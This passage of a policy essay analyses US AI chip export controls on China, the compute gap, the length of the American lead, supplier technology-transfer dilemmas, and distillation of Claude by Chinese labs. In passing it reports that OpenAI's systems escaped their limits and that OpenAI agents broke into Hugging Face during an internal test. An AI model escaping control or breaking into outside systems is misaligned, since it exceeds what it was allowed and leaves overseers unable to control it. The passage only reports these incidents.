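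| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips in data centers abroad | Tighter |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the 2023 changes were meant to close loopholes in the first rule. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, told the Senate that a new loophole opened in 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies in China still could not buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, he said, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could. BIS took a year to state publicly that the subsidiaries needed licenses too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says this requirement had been in force since November 2023.

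The H200 decision had less practical effect than it appeared to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption that it would refuse licenses to export these chips to China and Macau, but exporters still had to meet several conditions. One of them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, capped the total processing power of the exports at half of what went to customers in the United States.

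In July 2026 a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Feith suspected that Beijing was partly responsible, because some officials there may have wanted Chinese labs to depend on Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough to buy about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. In November it stopped shipping the licensed chips without saying why (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

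Until November 2026, the rules had a larger gap. They covered chips that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data center in Malaysia. BIS now requires a license when an exporter knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of raw speed. Nvidia's H100 chip (2022) scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule applies to any foreign site large enough to train one.

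Data centers that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is an American company. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two months earlier that the Chinese "won't pause".

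### How much the controls slow Chinese labs

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite photographs in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much electricity the equipment inside could use, and calculated how many Huawei chips that would power. They estimated about 113,000 chips, which together are as fast as 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

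Huawei's Horinger data center has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Even the top of the estimated range for Horinger would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

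Electricity and buildings constrain China much less than chips do. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. That is an American lead of a little over two to one in data centers of all kinds, while Nvidia leads Huawei by about 26 to one in new AI computing power. China would therefore plausibly have much more AI compute if it could buy the chips freely.

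Export controls explain part of this shortage. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept its most advanced chip-printing machines out of China since 2019, and Chinese factories have not found a substitute. Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China many other chipmaking tools, which Feith regards as the central gap in the policy. These sales are a case of foreign availability, in which a restricted buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier the controls don't cover.

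#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese labs have also obtained a lot of compute that the rules were meant to keep from them. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over a scheme to divert servers worth $2.5 billion.

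China may have gained access to even more chips by renting them abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. The forecast for the end of 2027, made before the November rule, was 2.8 million.

| Source of compute for China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
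| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled in through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million |
| Chips rented abroad by the end of 2027, as forecast before the new rule | 2.8 million |
| Three million H200s, if the United States sold them | About 3 million |

These amounts cannot be added together, because some are a year's production and others are totals at one moment. But they show that Chinese labs could rent more compute abroad in 2026 than Huawei produced all year. The rental rule could therefore restrict Chinese labs more than any measure since 2022, if BIS enforces it. As for unrestricted chip sales, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

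There are early signs that US restrictions are working. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter said Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected to need a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas compute. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and might not release it before 2027. Asian data centers had begun seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones.

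But Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cutoff, and nobody has yet measured a delay that long. Z.AI was already late when the rule took effect, and one of the sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved defenses against distillation, so chip controls do not explain all of it. Z.AI also adapted quickly. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

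#### Replacing Nvidia with Huawei

Chinese labs can also switch to domestic chips, at least for some work. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, some popular models already run on Chinese-made chips when they answer users' questions. Answering questions is easier for these chips than training models. Huawei designed one version of its latest chip, the Ascend 950, for reading the user's prompt, which can use slower memory than writing the answer.

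Chinese chips are further behind in training models than in running them, and Hugging Face says they are only beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if Huawei's chips never train a leading model, using them to answer questions could free Nvidia chips for training.

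Kyle Chan worries that the controls made China's chip program more urgent. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. That shows China would have tried to build its own chips anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. A ban on Nvidia's chips also gives Huawei customers who have to use its products and help it fix the faults. So far the controls have hurt China more than they have helped it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

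### From fewer chips to a longer lead

A huge gap in chips has so far produced a fairly small gap in models. Some simple arithmetic shows why the two need not match. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year. On compute alone, the follower needs

log *R* / log *g*

years to reach the leader's present level. With Parrack's ratio of nine to one and a growth factor of 4, which is only an assumption, that comes to about 19 months. But most testers have recently found Chinese models only four to eight months behind.

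Distillation and published American methods probably make up some of the difference. Efficient engineering may also help, as may American labs' use of many of their chips to serve customers. If these factors persist, taking more chips away from China will add less to the American lead than one might expect. The lead also grows only with the logarithm of the chip advantage, so if the United States doubled its advantage from nine to one to 18 to one, the follower would fall only another six months behind.

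Moonshot's expected delay also matters less than it seems to. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag grows to 12 months just before the next release and averages nine. With a year between releases, it grows to 18 months and averages 12. Doubling the wait therefore adds three months to the average lag, provided the new models are no further behind on release day.

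#### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a much larger estimate. It describes two possible futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and their lead is still growing, so the abilities that American models gain in 2028 reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, China is only a few months behind, has adopted AI faster across its economy and army, and sells cheap systems around the world.

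The two scenarios differ in what Washington does in the meantime. Anthropic wants it to bring about the better one by stopping Chinese labs from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, tightening controls on chipmaking machines, and punishing distillation. Anthropic thinks these labs have kept up through talent, loopholes and copying, and would fall behind if they had only talent. The 19 months calculated above fall within Anthropic's range, so the estimate is reasonable if Washington does close the loopholes and stop the copying.

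They may not close so completely. By November the United States had introduced its rental rule and American labs had strengthened their defenses against distillation, two of the measures Anthropic asked for. But the forecast Ahmed reported that month was still for a gap of only nine months. Anthropic also gives little weight to Chinese ingenuity, arguing that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes compute too. That is probably true over several years. But if GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size, a Chinese lab has made up for a large shortage of chips at least once.

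Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it competes with the cheap Chinese models that these policies would hold back. Everlyn and colleagues, who take the opposite view, have an interest too. They wrote in September that China "sits at the frontier of the global model race" in an article introducing their own data on Chinese data centers.

A lead of nine to 12 months is therefore a safer guess than 24 months. It would still be the longest lead American labs have had since January 2025, when DeepSeek made Chinese competition a common worry.

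### What American labs would do with the time

American labs have rarely used a lead over China to slow down. Google hurried to launch Bard in response to OpenAI, and OpenAI compressed its safety tests for GPT-4o in response to Google, though no Chinese lab was pressing either of them. OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 was also a response to Google.

Chinese competition did affect OpenAI's release plans at least once. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sam Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". So a longer Chinese lag might remove an occasional reason to hurry, but the usual reasons would remain.

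OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 because its own systems had escaped their limits. The pauses came soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made China look unusually close behind. If the size of China's lag determined how careful American labs were, OpenAI should have paused when China was further behind.

Amodei's phrase "between me and Demis" also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI. He and Hassabis have both said they would like a slower pace, so they are probably the easiest pair to get to agree. Hassabis said in Davos that a slower pace "would require some coordination" among countries as well as companies. If only their two labs slowed down, OpenAI would still be a few weeks behind them or already ahead.

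Anthropic's own policy has the same limitation. Even if Chinese AI collapsed completely, Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply while OpenAI and Google were close behind, unless both could show that they were careful too.

In Li Gan's model, a month's delay is justified only if it reduces danger by a certain amount. Going from four equally matched labs to three lowers that threshold by only about a fifth, while a common rule for the remaining three lowers it by 97 percent. Removing a Chinese lab that is already months behind would have even less effect than removing an equally matched one, because the leaders are mostly racing each other.

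#### Who wants a larger lead, and why

Anthropic argues that a close race with China makes labs release models sooner, with fewer tests, and makes governments afraid to regulate. The claim about governments is persuasive. Ted Cruz used China as a reason to reject European-style regulation, and a lead of a year or more would weaken that objection.

But many supporters of export controls don't want to use the extra time for caution. Feith told the Senate that strict controls on China fit well with light regulation at home, and described them as a way to let American companies thrive. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, nobody slows down. American labs keep releasing models far more capable than the last ones, and the lead keeps growing. Anthropic does mention "breathing room", but as time for democracies to set rules and norms.

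A Chinese lag has some value even if American labs don't slow down, because it gives defenders time to repair software. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters of Kimi K3 less than four months later. If Chinese developers took a year to match a new American model, defenders would have three times as long before anyone could download a similar one. Anthropic also points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, so the models delayed by export controls may be less carefully tested than most.

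Amodei's claim works better as an argument about law. American law can bind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but not DeepSeek. If DeepSeek is a year behind, Congress could slow all the American labs without immediately giving up the country's lead. Export controls would then make a domestic rule less risky, but Congress would still have to pass one.

### Slowing down without China

Some people think the United States could slow down even without an agreement. The newsletter essay *America First* starts from the claim that people who say China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down sometimes also say that Chinese labs make progress by copying American models. If copying explains most of China's progress, a slower American frontier would slow China too, and no treaty would be necessary.

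How long a lead would last depends on how much Chinese labs copy. Suppose American labs have a lead of *L* months and cut their speed to a fraction *s* of what it was. Let φ be the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this share slows down with the American frontier. Chinese labs then catch up after

*L* / [(1 − φ)(1 − *s*)] months.

| Share of Chinese progress from copying | Time to catch up, with a nine-month lead and American labs at half speed |
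|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| A quarter | 24 months |
| Half | 36 months |
| All | Never |

The formula is too favorable to the American side, because Chinese labs can keep copying existing models while they are behind. They might draw level after 18 months, whatever share of their progress comes from copying. After that, they would have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on their own research. If half their progress had come from copying, they would then move at half their old speed, which is the same speed as the American labs, and would not pull ahead.

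Nobody knows how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. *America First* relies on a few social media posts, including a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech. It describes its own argument as speculation and calls for someone to measure the share. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use. Both points suggest that the share is well below 100%.

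The essay also suggests a milder version, in which American labs release new abilities to the public more slowly but continue their research internally. Chinese labs would have less to copy, and American labs would keep their lead. This would help against criminals and hostile governments that misuse public models. It would do very little about loss of control, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

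Other evidence supports at least a limited slowdown. Abu Baker estimated that American labs could slow down for a month without losing the lead, and at half speed a nine-month lead would last for a year and a half even if Chinese labs copied nothing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is likely enough to win and fears a catastrophe enough should pause even if the weaker state races. Export controls make the United States more likely to be in that position.

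An American slowdown would still need a rule that binds the American labs and a way to tell when their lead is running out. The lead would be harder to judge if Chinese labs kept their best models private, which Anthropic reports they are starting to do.

### Whether controls make an agreement harder

A slowdown by the United States alone could last only as long as its lead, so a longer slowdown would eventually need China's consent. Critics of export controls say the controls make that consent less likely. A country that cannot buy chips will probably see the controls as an attempt to hold it down, and will suspect that any proposal for a joint slowdown has the same purpose. *America First* notes that China's leaders have already warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. An agreement to stop at today's level would also leave China in second place, which is a bad offer for a country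 that expects its own chips to improve.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage, because it can then ask for more. This assumes that a weaker rival is more willing to stop. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, if the leader pauses, the weaker state does slightly better by racing, since a small chance of winning is worth more to it than the extra safety. So a large lead makes it safer for the United States to pause, but may not make China want to pause too.

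Countries facing export restrictions have both negotiated with their rivals and gone to war with them. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union from 1949 until after the Cold War, yet the two superpowers signed major arms treaties in 1972 and 1987. But when the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan's leaders decided to go to war before their reserves ran out. China has less reason to make such a desperate choice because it can still make some chips, rent others and smuggle more. More effective controls would give it more reason, and most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own.

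So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Bessent described the US-China dialogue on advanced AI in the same month that BIS restricted rentals. But without a commitment to slow down, the dialogue is only weak evidence that controls and an agreement can coexist.

The United States could also offer China chips in return for inspections or a limit on the largest training runs. Both governments already treat the controls as negotiable. Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and his administration shelved a rule on Chinese companies' affiliates after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Selling chips would be risky because China would still have them if the agreement failed. Renting China access to chips in data centers outside the country would be safer, since the owner could switch it off. Either offer would give the United States the most leverage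 while China is short of chips, which will be until about 2030 if Epoch AI is right about Huawei.

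## Selling technology or giving up know-how because a competitor would

Unlike a rented chip, which its owner can switch off, a blueprint cannot be taken back once a company hands it over. Large buyers often demand blueprints, training and a local partner as part of a purchase. Suppliers often agree, even when they expect the buyer to become a competitor, because they think another supplier would accept the same terms. Their argument is easier to judge than most such arguments about AI, because the suppliers bear much of the harm themselves and some of the sales are old enough to show what they gained.

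### A contract worth 10

Suppose two suppliers can build what a foreign buyer wants. The contract is worth 10 to a supplier that wins all of it, or 5 each if they split it. The buyer prefers a supplier that also transfers its know-how. If either does, the buyer's own industry becomes able to compete, which later costs both suppliers 4 each.

| | Other supplier refuses | Other supplier transfers |
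|---|---|---|
| **Supplier refuses** | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| **Supplier transfers** | 6, −4 | 1, 1 |

If neither supplier transfers, each gets 5. If only one transfers, it wins the whole contract and gets 10 − 4 = 6, while the other gets no contract and still loses 4. If both transfer, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. Whatever the other does, a supplier does better by transferring, because 6 is more than 5 and 1 is more than −4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each supplier ends up with 1 instead of 5.

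A sole supplier would refuse to hand over its know-how, because it can sell the product alone for 10 instead of accepting 6 for a deal that includes the know-how. It would agree only if the buyer could do without the product, since 6 is better than no sale.

A law that forbids both suppliers to transfer know-how restores each one's payoff to 5. But if a third supplier operates in a country without such a law, it can offer the know-how and take the whole contract, leaving the other two with −4 each. Without any law, all three would transfer the know-how and split the contract, and each would end up with 10/3 − 4, or about −0.7. So a law that doesn't cover one capable supplier can leave the companies it binds worse off than no law would, and the buyer still gets the know-how.

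The size of the later loss matters only if the other supplier refuses. If the other supplier transfers, refusing doesn't prevent the loss. If the other refuses, transferring alone pays 10 minus the loss, which is better than the 5 from refusing only when the loss is below 5. If both suppliers expected to lose 6, and each trusted the other to refuse, both would refuse. Suppliers that underestimate how quickly a buyer will learn may therefore give up know-how they could have kept.

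### High-speed trains in China

By 2003 China had spent nearly a decade trying to develop its own high-speed train. Its most advanced prototype overheated at top speed and kept breaking down. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, decided to buy foreign trains on condition that the sellers taught Chinese companies to build them. In 2004 the ministry invited bids for about 200 trains. According to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a critical study by an American think tank, winning bidders had to transfer technology and let the trains carry a Chinese brand.

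Two Japanese companies, Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo, refused to sell their technology. China's railway ministry turned to Kawasaki, which agreed over the objections of other Japanese companies and won an order for 60 trains. Kawasaki delivered three complete and sent six more for assembly in China, where its partner built the other 51. Germany's Siemens asked for 350 million yuan a train and another €390 million for the technology, and the ministry rejected its bid. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014), citing Chinese state media, says Siemens returned in 2005 with lower prices and a full transfer of technology, and won an order for 60 faster trains.

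*Heading Off Track* reports that executives at Siemens and Kawasaki feared their competitors would make a deal if they did not. They were right, as all four major suppliers (Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier and Kawasaki) signed transfer contracts with China's two train makers, according to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*. Hitachi refused, but China still got Japanese technology from Kawasaki. Siemens's first bid delayed its sale by only about a year.

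A single supplier could hardly have delayed China's industry by refusing, but all of them together could have delayed it by perhaps seven years. A ministry spokesman, Zhang Shuguang, said China might have needed more than a decade to catch up by itself. With foreign help, Chinese companies were producing high-speed trains within three years.

#### What the suppliers gained and lost

The contracts were valuable. ITIF puts the Japanese share of the first orders at about $800 million, while Barrett gives a higher figure of 9.3 billion yuan for Kawasaki's order. But foreign companies' share of the market soon became much smaller as the market grew much larger.

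| | 2002 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| China's spending on high-speed rail equipment | $6.3 billion | $23 billion |
| Foreign companies' share | About 70% | 15–20% |
| Foreign companies' sales | About $4.4 billion | $3.5–4.6 billion |

Alstom, Hitachi and Kawasaki each had around 20 percent of the world market between 2007 and 2009, but less than 10 percent from 2015 to 2020. Hitachi, which had not sold its technology, lost about as much of the market as the companies that had, much like the supplier in the example who refuses to sell and still loses 4. Part of the decline was unavoidable, because China was building most of the world's new lines and wanted its own companies to supply the trains.

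France's Alstom gave its Chinese partners ten key technologies and more than 25,000 documents, and trained over 500 of their staff. China later shut Alstom out of its high-speed rail market almost completely. From 2012 Alstom refused to transfer the technology for its fastest trains. Kawasaki's Chinese partner ended their cooperation in 2008 and began building new versions of Kawasaki's train, which it planned to export. Kawasaki had believed the contract limited use of the technology to China. Fortune (2013) reported that Kawasaki deeply regretted the partnership and had planned to sue over its patents, but *Heading Off Track* found no reported case of a foreign company filing such a suit.

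The suppliers also misjudged how quickly they would lose their advantage. Executives at Siemens and Kawasaki expected Chinese companies to need many years, perhaps decades, to become a threat. A Japanese executive who knew about the 2004 deal told the Financial Times that the companies involved "could not imagine" China would catch up so fast. With a better forecast, the suppliers might have refused together, but only if each had also trusted the others to refuse.

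People still disagree about how much technology the suppliers gave away, and both the foreign companies and China have a reason to exaggerate their own contribution. Foreign executives estimated in 2010 that about 90 percent of the technology in China's high-speed trains came from foreign partnerships or equipment. Jia Limin, who led China's high-speed rail innovation program, told the journalist Krystal Hu that China "couldn't achieve anything without them" but that the foreign companies would not share their core technology. Hu adds that China mobilized more than 10,000 rail specialists after deciding in 2006 to develop the technology itself.

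Although the suppliers lost, China gained the world's largest high-speed network, and the World Bank estimated that in 2015 it earned an economic return of 8 percent a year. A supplier that gives up train technology mainly risks its own profits and those of its competitors. If the know-how could help someone make a weapon or a dangerous AI model, other people would share the risk, and a good price for the supplier would not compensate them.

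#### Companies that want someone to forbid the sale

China bought power-plant turbines in a similar way in the early 2000s. In *China's "Forced" Technology Transfer Problem*, the economist Branstetter (2018) explains that General Electric and its competitors considered the Chinese market too big to ignore, and each knew that if it refused China's terms, another was likely to accept them. Because state-owned companies dominated Chinese power generation, the government could set the same terms for nearly every large sale. Branstetter compares this arrangement to a buyers' cartel that plays sellers off against each other.

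Branstetter proposed that a US government committee review transfers of critical technology to Chinese companies that American suppliers do not control. The committee could order suppliers to reveal whether anyone had pressured them, which would let them tell buyers they had no choice but to report it. Companies rarely complain in public because they fear retaliation. He also warned that the United States would need its European and Asian allies, because American companies are seldom the only ones with an important technology. A German or Japanese company that remained free to sell would be like the third supplier in the example.

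### Foreign availability

Governments face the same problem when they restrict exports. Under US export regulations, a product has foreign availability when it comes from a source outside the United States, the restricted country can get it, its quality is comparable to the American product's, and there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. An exporter can ask the Commerce Department to assess whether a product meets these conditions. Even if it does, the government can keep the control on national security grounds, and can try to persuade the other supplier's government to restrict sales too.

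These conditions are much stricter than the usual claim that "someone else will sell it." A foreign company might have a prototype but no factory, or a factory whose full capacity is already sold. Its product might also be good enough for one purpose but not for the one that worries the government.

#### Satellites and chipmaking machines

US controls on commercial satellites show what can happen when foreign suppliers are able and willing to replace American ones. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets. After allegations that two of the companies had helped China understand its launch failures, Congress ordered the government in October 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as weapons, starting in March 1999. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts. One of them, Thales Alenia Space, built Chinasat 6B, which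 a Chinese rocket put into orbit in 2007.

American satellite makers lost customers in other countries too, because foreign buyers wanted to avoid the long licensing process. By a common industry estimate, their share of the world market fell from about three-quarters in 1995 to a quarter ten years later, although a slump in the telecommunications business also changed who was buying. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the weapons list the following year, but exports to China remained forbidden. For most of the intervening years, American companies were in the position of suppliers who obey the law and lose the contract to a competitor.

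The European satellites were less independent of American parts than they seemed. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American parts maker, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled components without licenses, including some for such satellites. If the US government had checked the supply chain earlier, it might have found that it could still restrict the satellites.

By contrast, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors in older machines, never brought an extreme ultraviolet machine to market. The light's wavelength, 13.5 nanometers, is short enough to draw the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. To produce it, the machine fires a laser at tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. It makes the light source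 at a subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government some influence over exports.

In 2019, the Dutch government withheld an export license for a Chinese order of ASML's machines. ASML lost the sale, but no competitor could fill the order. Feith calls these machines the clearest example of a control that worked. A sole supplier may still want to sell, but it cannot excuse the sale by saying that someone else would.

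A sole supplier can lose its position if someone else builds a competing machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. ASML also has competitors in older types of machines. Feith told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese companies were undercutting American toolmakers, which had to obey stricter US rules. He supported a bill that would press those countries to match the American rules and, if they refused, would apply US law to foreign machines that depend on American technology.

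### Would Huawei replace Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argues that American restrictions on selling chips to China mainly help Huawei. In December 2026 he told Congress that a complete ban would push China to expand its own chip industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits but said the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China."

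Huang has made the replaceability claim more strongly elsewhere. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports that in May he said China did not need Nvidia's chips because it had all the chips it needed, and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence." eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. But *What Nvidia’s CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in October he said Nvidia "could be of great service" to China by providing computing power important to its economy. Nvidia's chips could hardly be of great service if Huawei already supplied everything China needed.

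#### Quality and quantity

China can certainly buy chips from Huawei, which is outside American control, so the question is whether those chips are good enough and whether there are enough of them. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave a more favorable account in June 2025. He said that Chinese chips were one generation behind but that Huawei was finding ways to compensate (Fortune, 2025).

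Some of the disagreement arises because people compare Huawei's chips with different Nvidia chips. City AM's *Nvidia boss tells China ‘We won’t operate where we’re not wanted’* reports that Beijing had concluded Chinese chips performed about as well as Nvidia's. At the time, Nvidia could offer China only weakened versions of its products. Huawei may well be able to replace those, but that does not show it can replace the more powerful H200, let alone Nvidia's best chips.

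Analysts agree that Huawei is far behind in quantity. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's production in 2026 would equal about 1 to 2 percent of the American total. Anthropic cites an analysis with a projection of Huawei's computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is also about 4 percent.

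Huawei also cannot increase its output much in the short term, because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. To replace three million H200s and still supply its present customers, it would need more than four times the output Epoch AI expects it to have in 2026. If Nvidia refuses an order of that size, Huawei can win the customer but cannot supply the same computing power.

Chinese regulators believed domestic supply was sufficient, according to the Financial Times' sources, but they also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Executives at China's AI companies have complained of shortages. One works at a large cloud company and has more reason than Nvidia or Beijing to know what it lacks. According to Anthropic, he called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed concerns that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

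| | Commercial satellites, 1999–2014 | Extreme ultraviolet machines | Nvidia's H200, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier outside the control | European manufacturers | None | Huawei |
| Comparable quality | Yes | No working competitor | No |
| Sufficient quantity | Yes, for most buyers | None | No |
| What the control does | Moves sales to Europe | Keeps the machines out of China | Reduces China's computing power but gives Huawei customers |

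#### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Huang has a better argument about the future. If Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei earns less to spend on research, and those companies keep writing software for Nvidia's products. On this view, the United States should sell to China because Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia, and the sales might keep it from ever doing so. This is almost the opposite of saying that China already has all the chips it needs.

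Selling trains to China did not keep it dependent on foreign train makers, but Kawasaki and Alstom also taught their Chinese customers to build trains. Buying a chip does not teach a company how to manufacture one, so Nvidia could sell chips to China for years without passing on that kind of know-how.

The Chinese government's decisions are a bigger problem for Huang's argument. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20, and that China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips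 when Trump allowed sales of the H200. A government determined to avoid dependence may allow imports only until Huawei can meet demand.

The same resistance weakens Nvidia's claim that it is losing sales to competitors because of the controls. Huang often says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero, but Nusca explains that both American controls and Beijing's opposition caused the fall. Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring those sales back.

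Nvidia has a large financial interest in the argument. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. He could still be right, and Huawei does benefit from having fewer foreign competitors at home. Phenomenal World, which doesn't sell chips, also argues that the restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But it relies mainly on DeepSeek's success with efficient models, which is better evidence of Chinese programmers' skill than of how many chips Huawei can make.

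Huang compares AI to a cake with five layers, which include chips and models, and says that America should compete in every layer. Feith replies that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong measure of success. Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both around the world, so Nvidia's success in China might hurt other American companies. Which argument is stronger depends on whether controlling the chip market matters more than models do. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to China, it would deny the country a good deal of computing power that Huawei could not supply for at least the next few years.

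### Releasing models that others can copy

An AI lab can also give away know-how when it sells access to a model, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The competitor does not need the original model's parameters or training code. Labs also use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) therefore questioned how to distinguish copying from standard industry practice.

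In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis and computer use |
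| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the labs bought access from resellers that spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Text like this is useful for training a model to reason.

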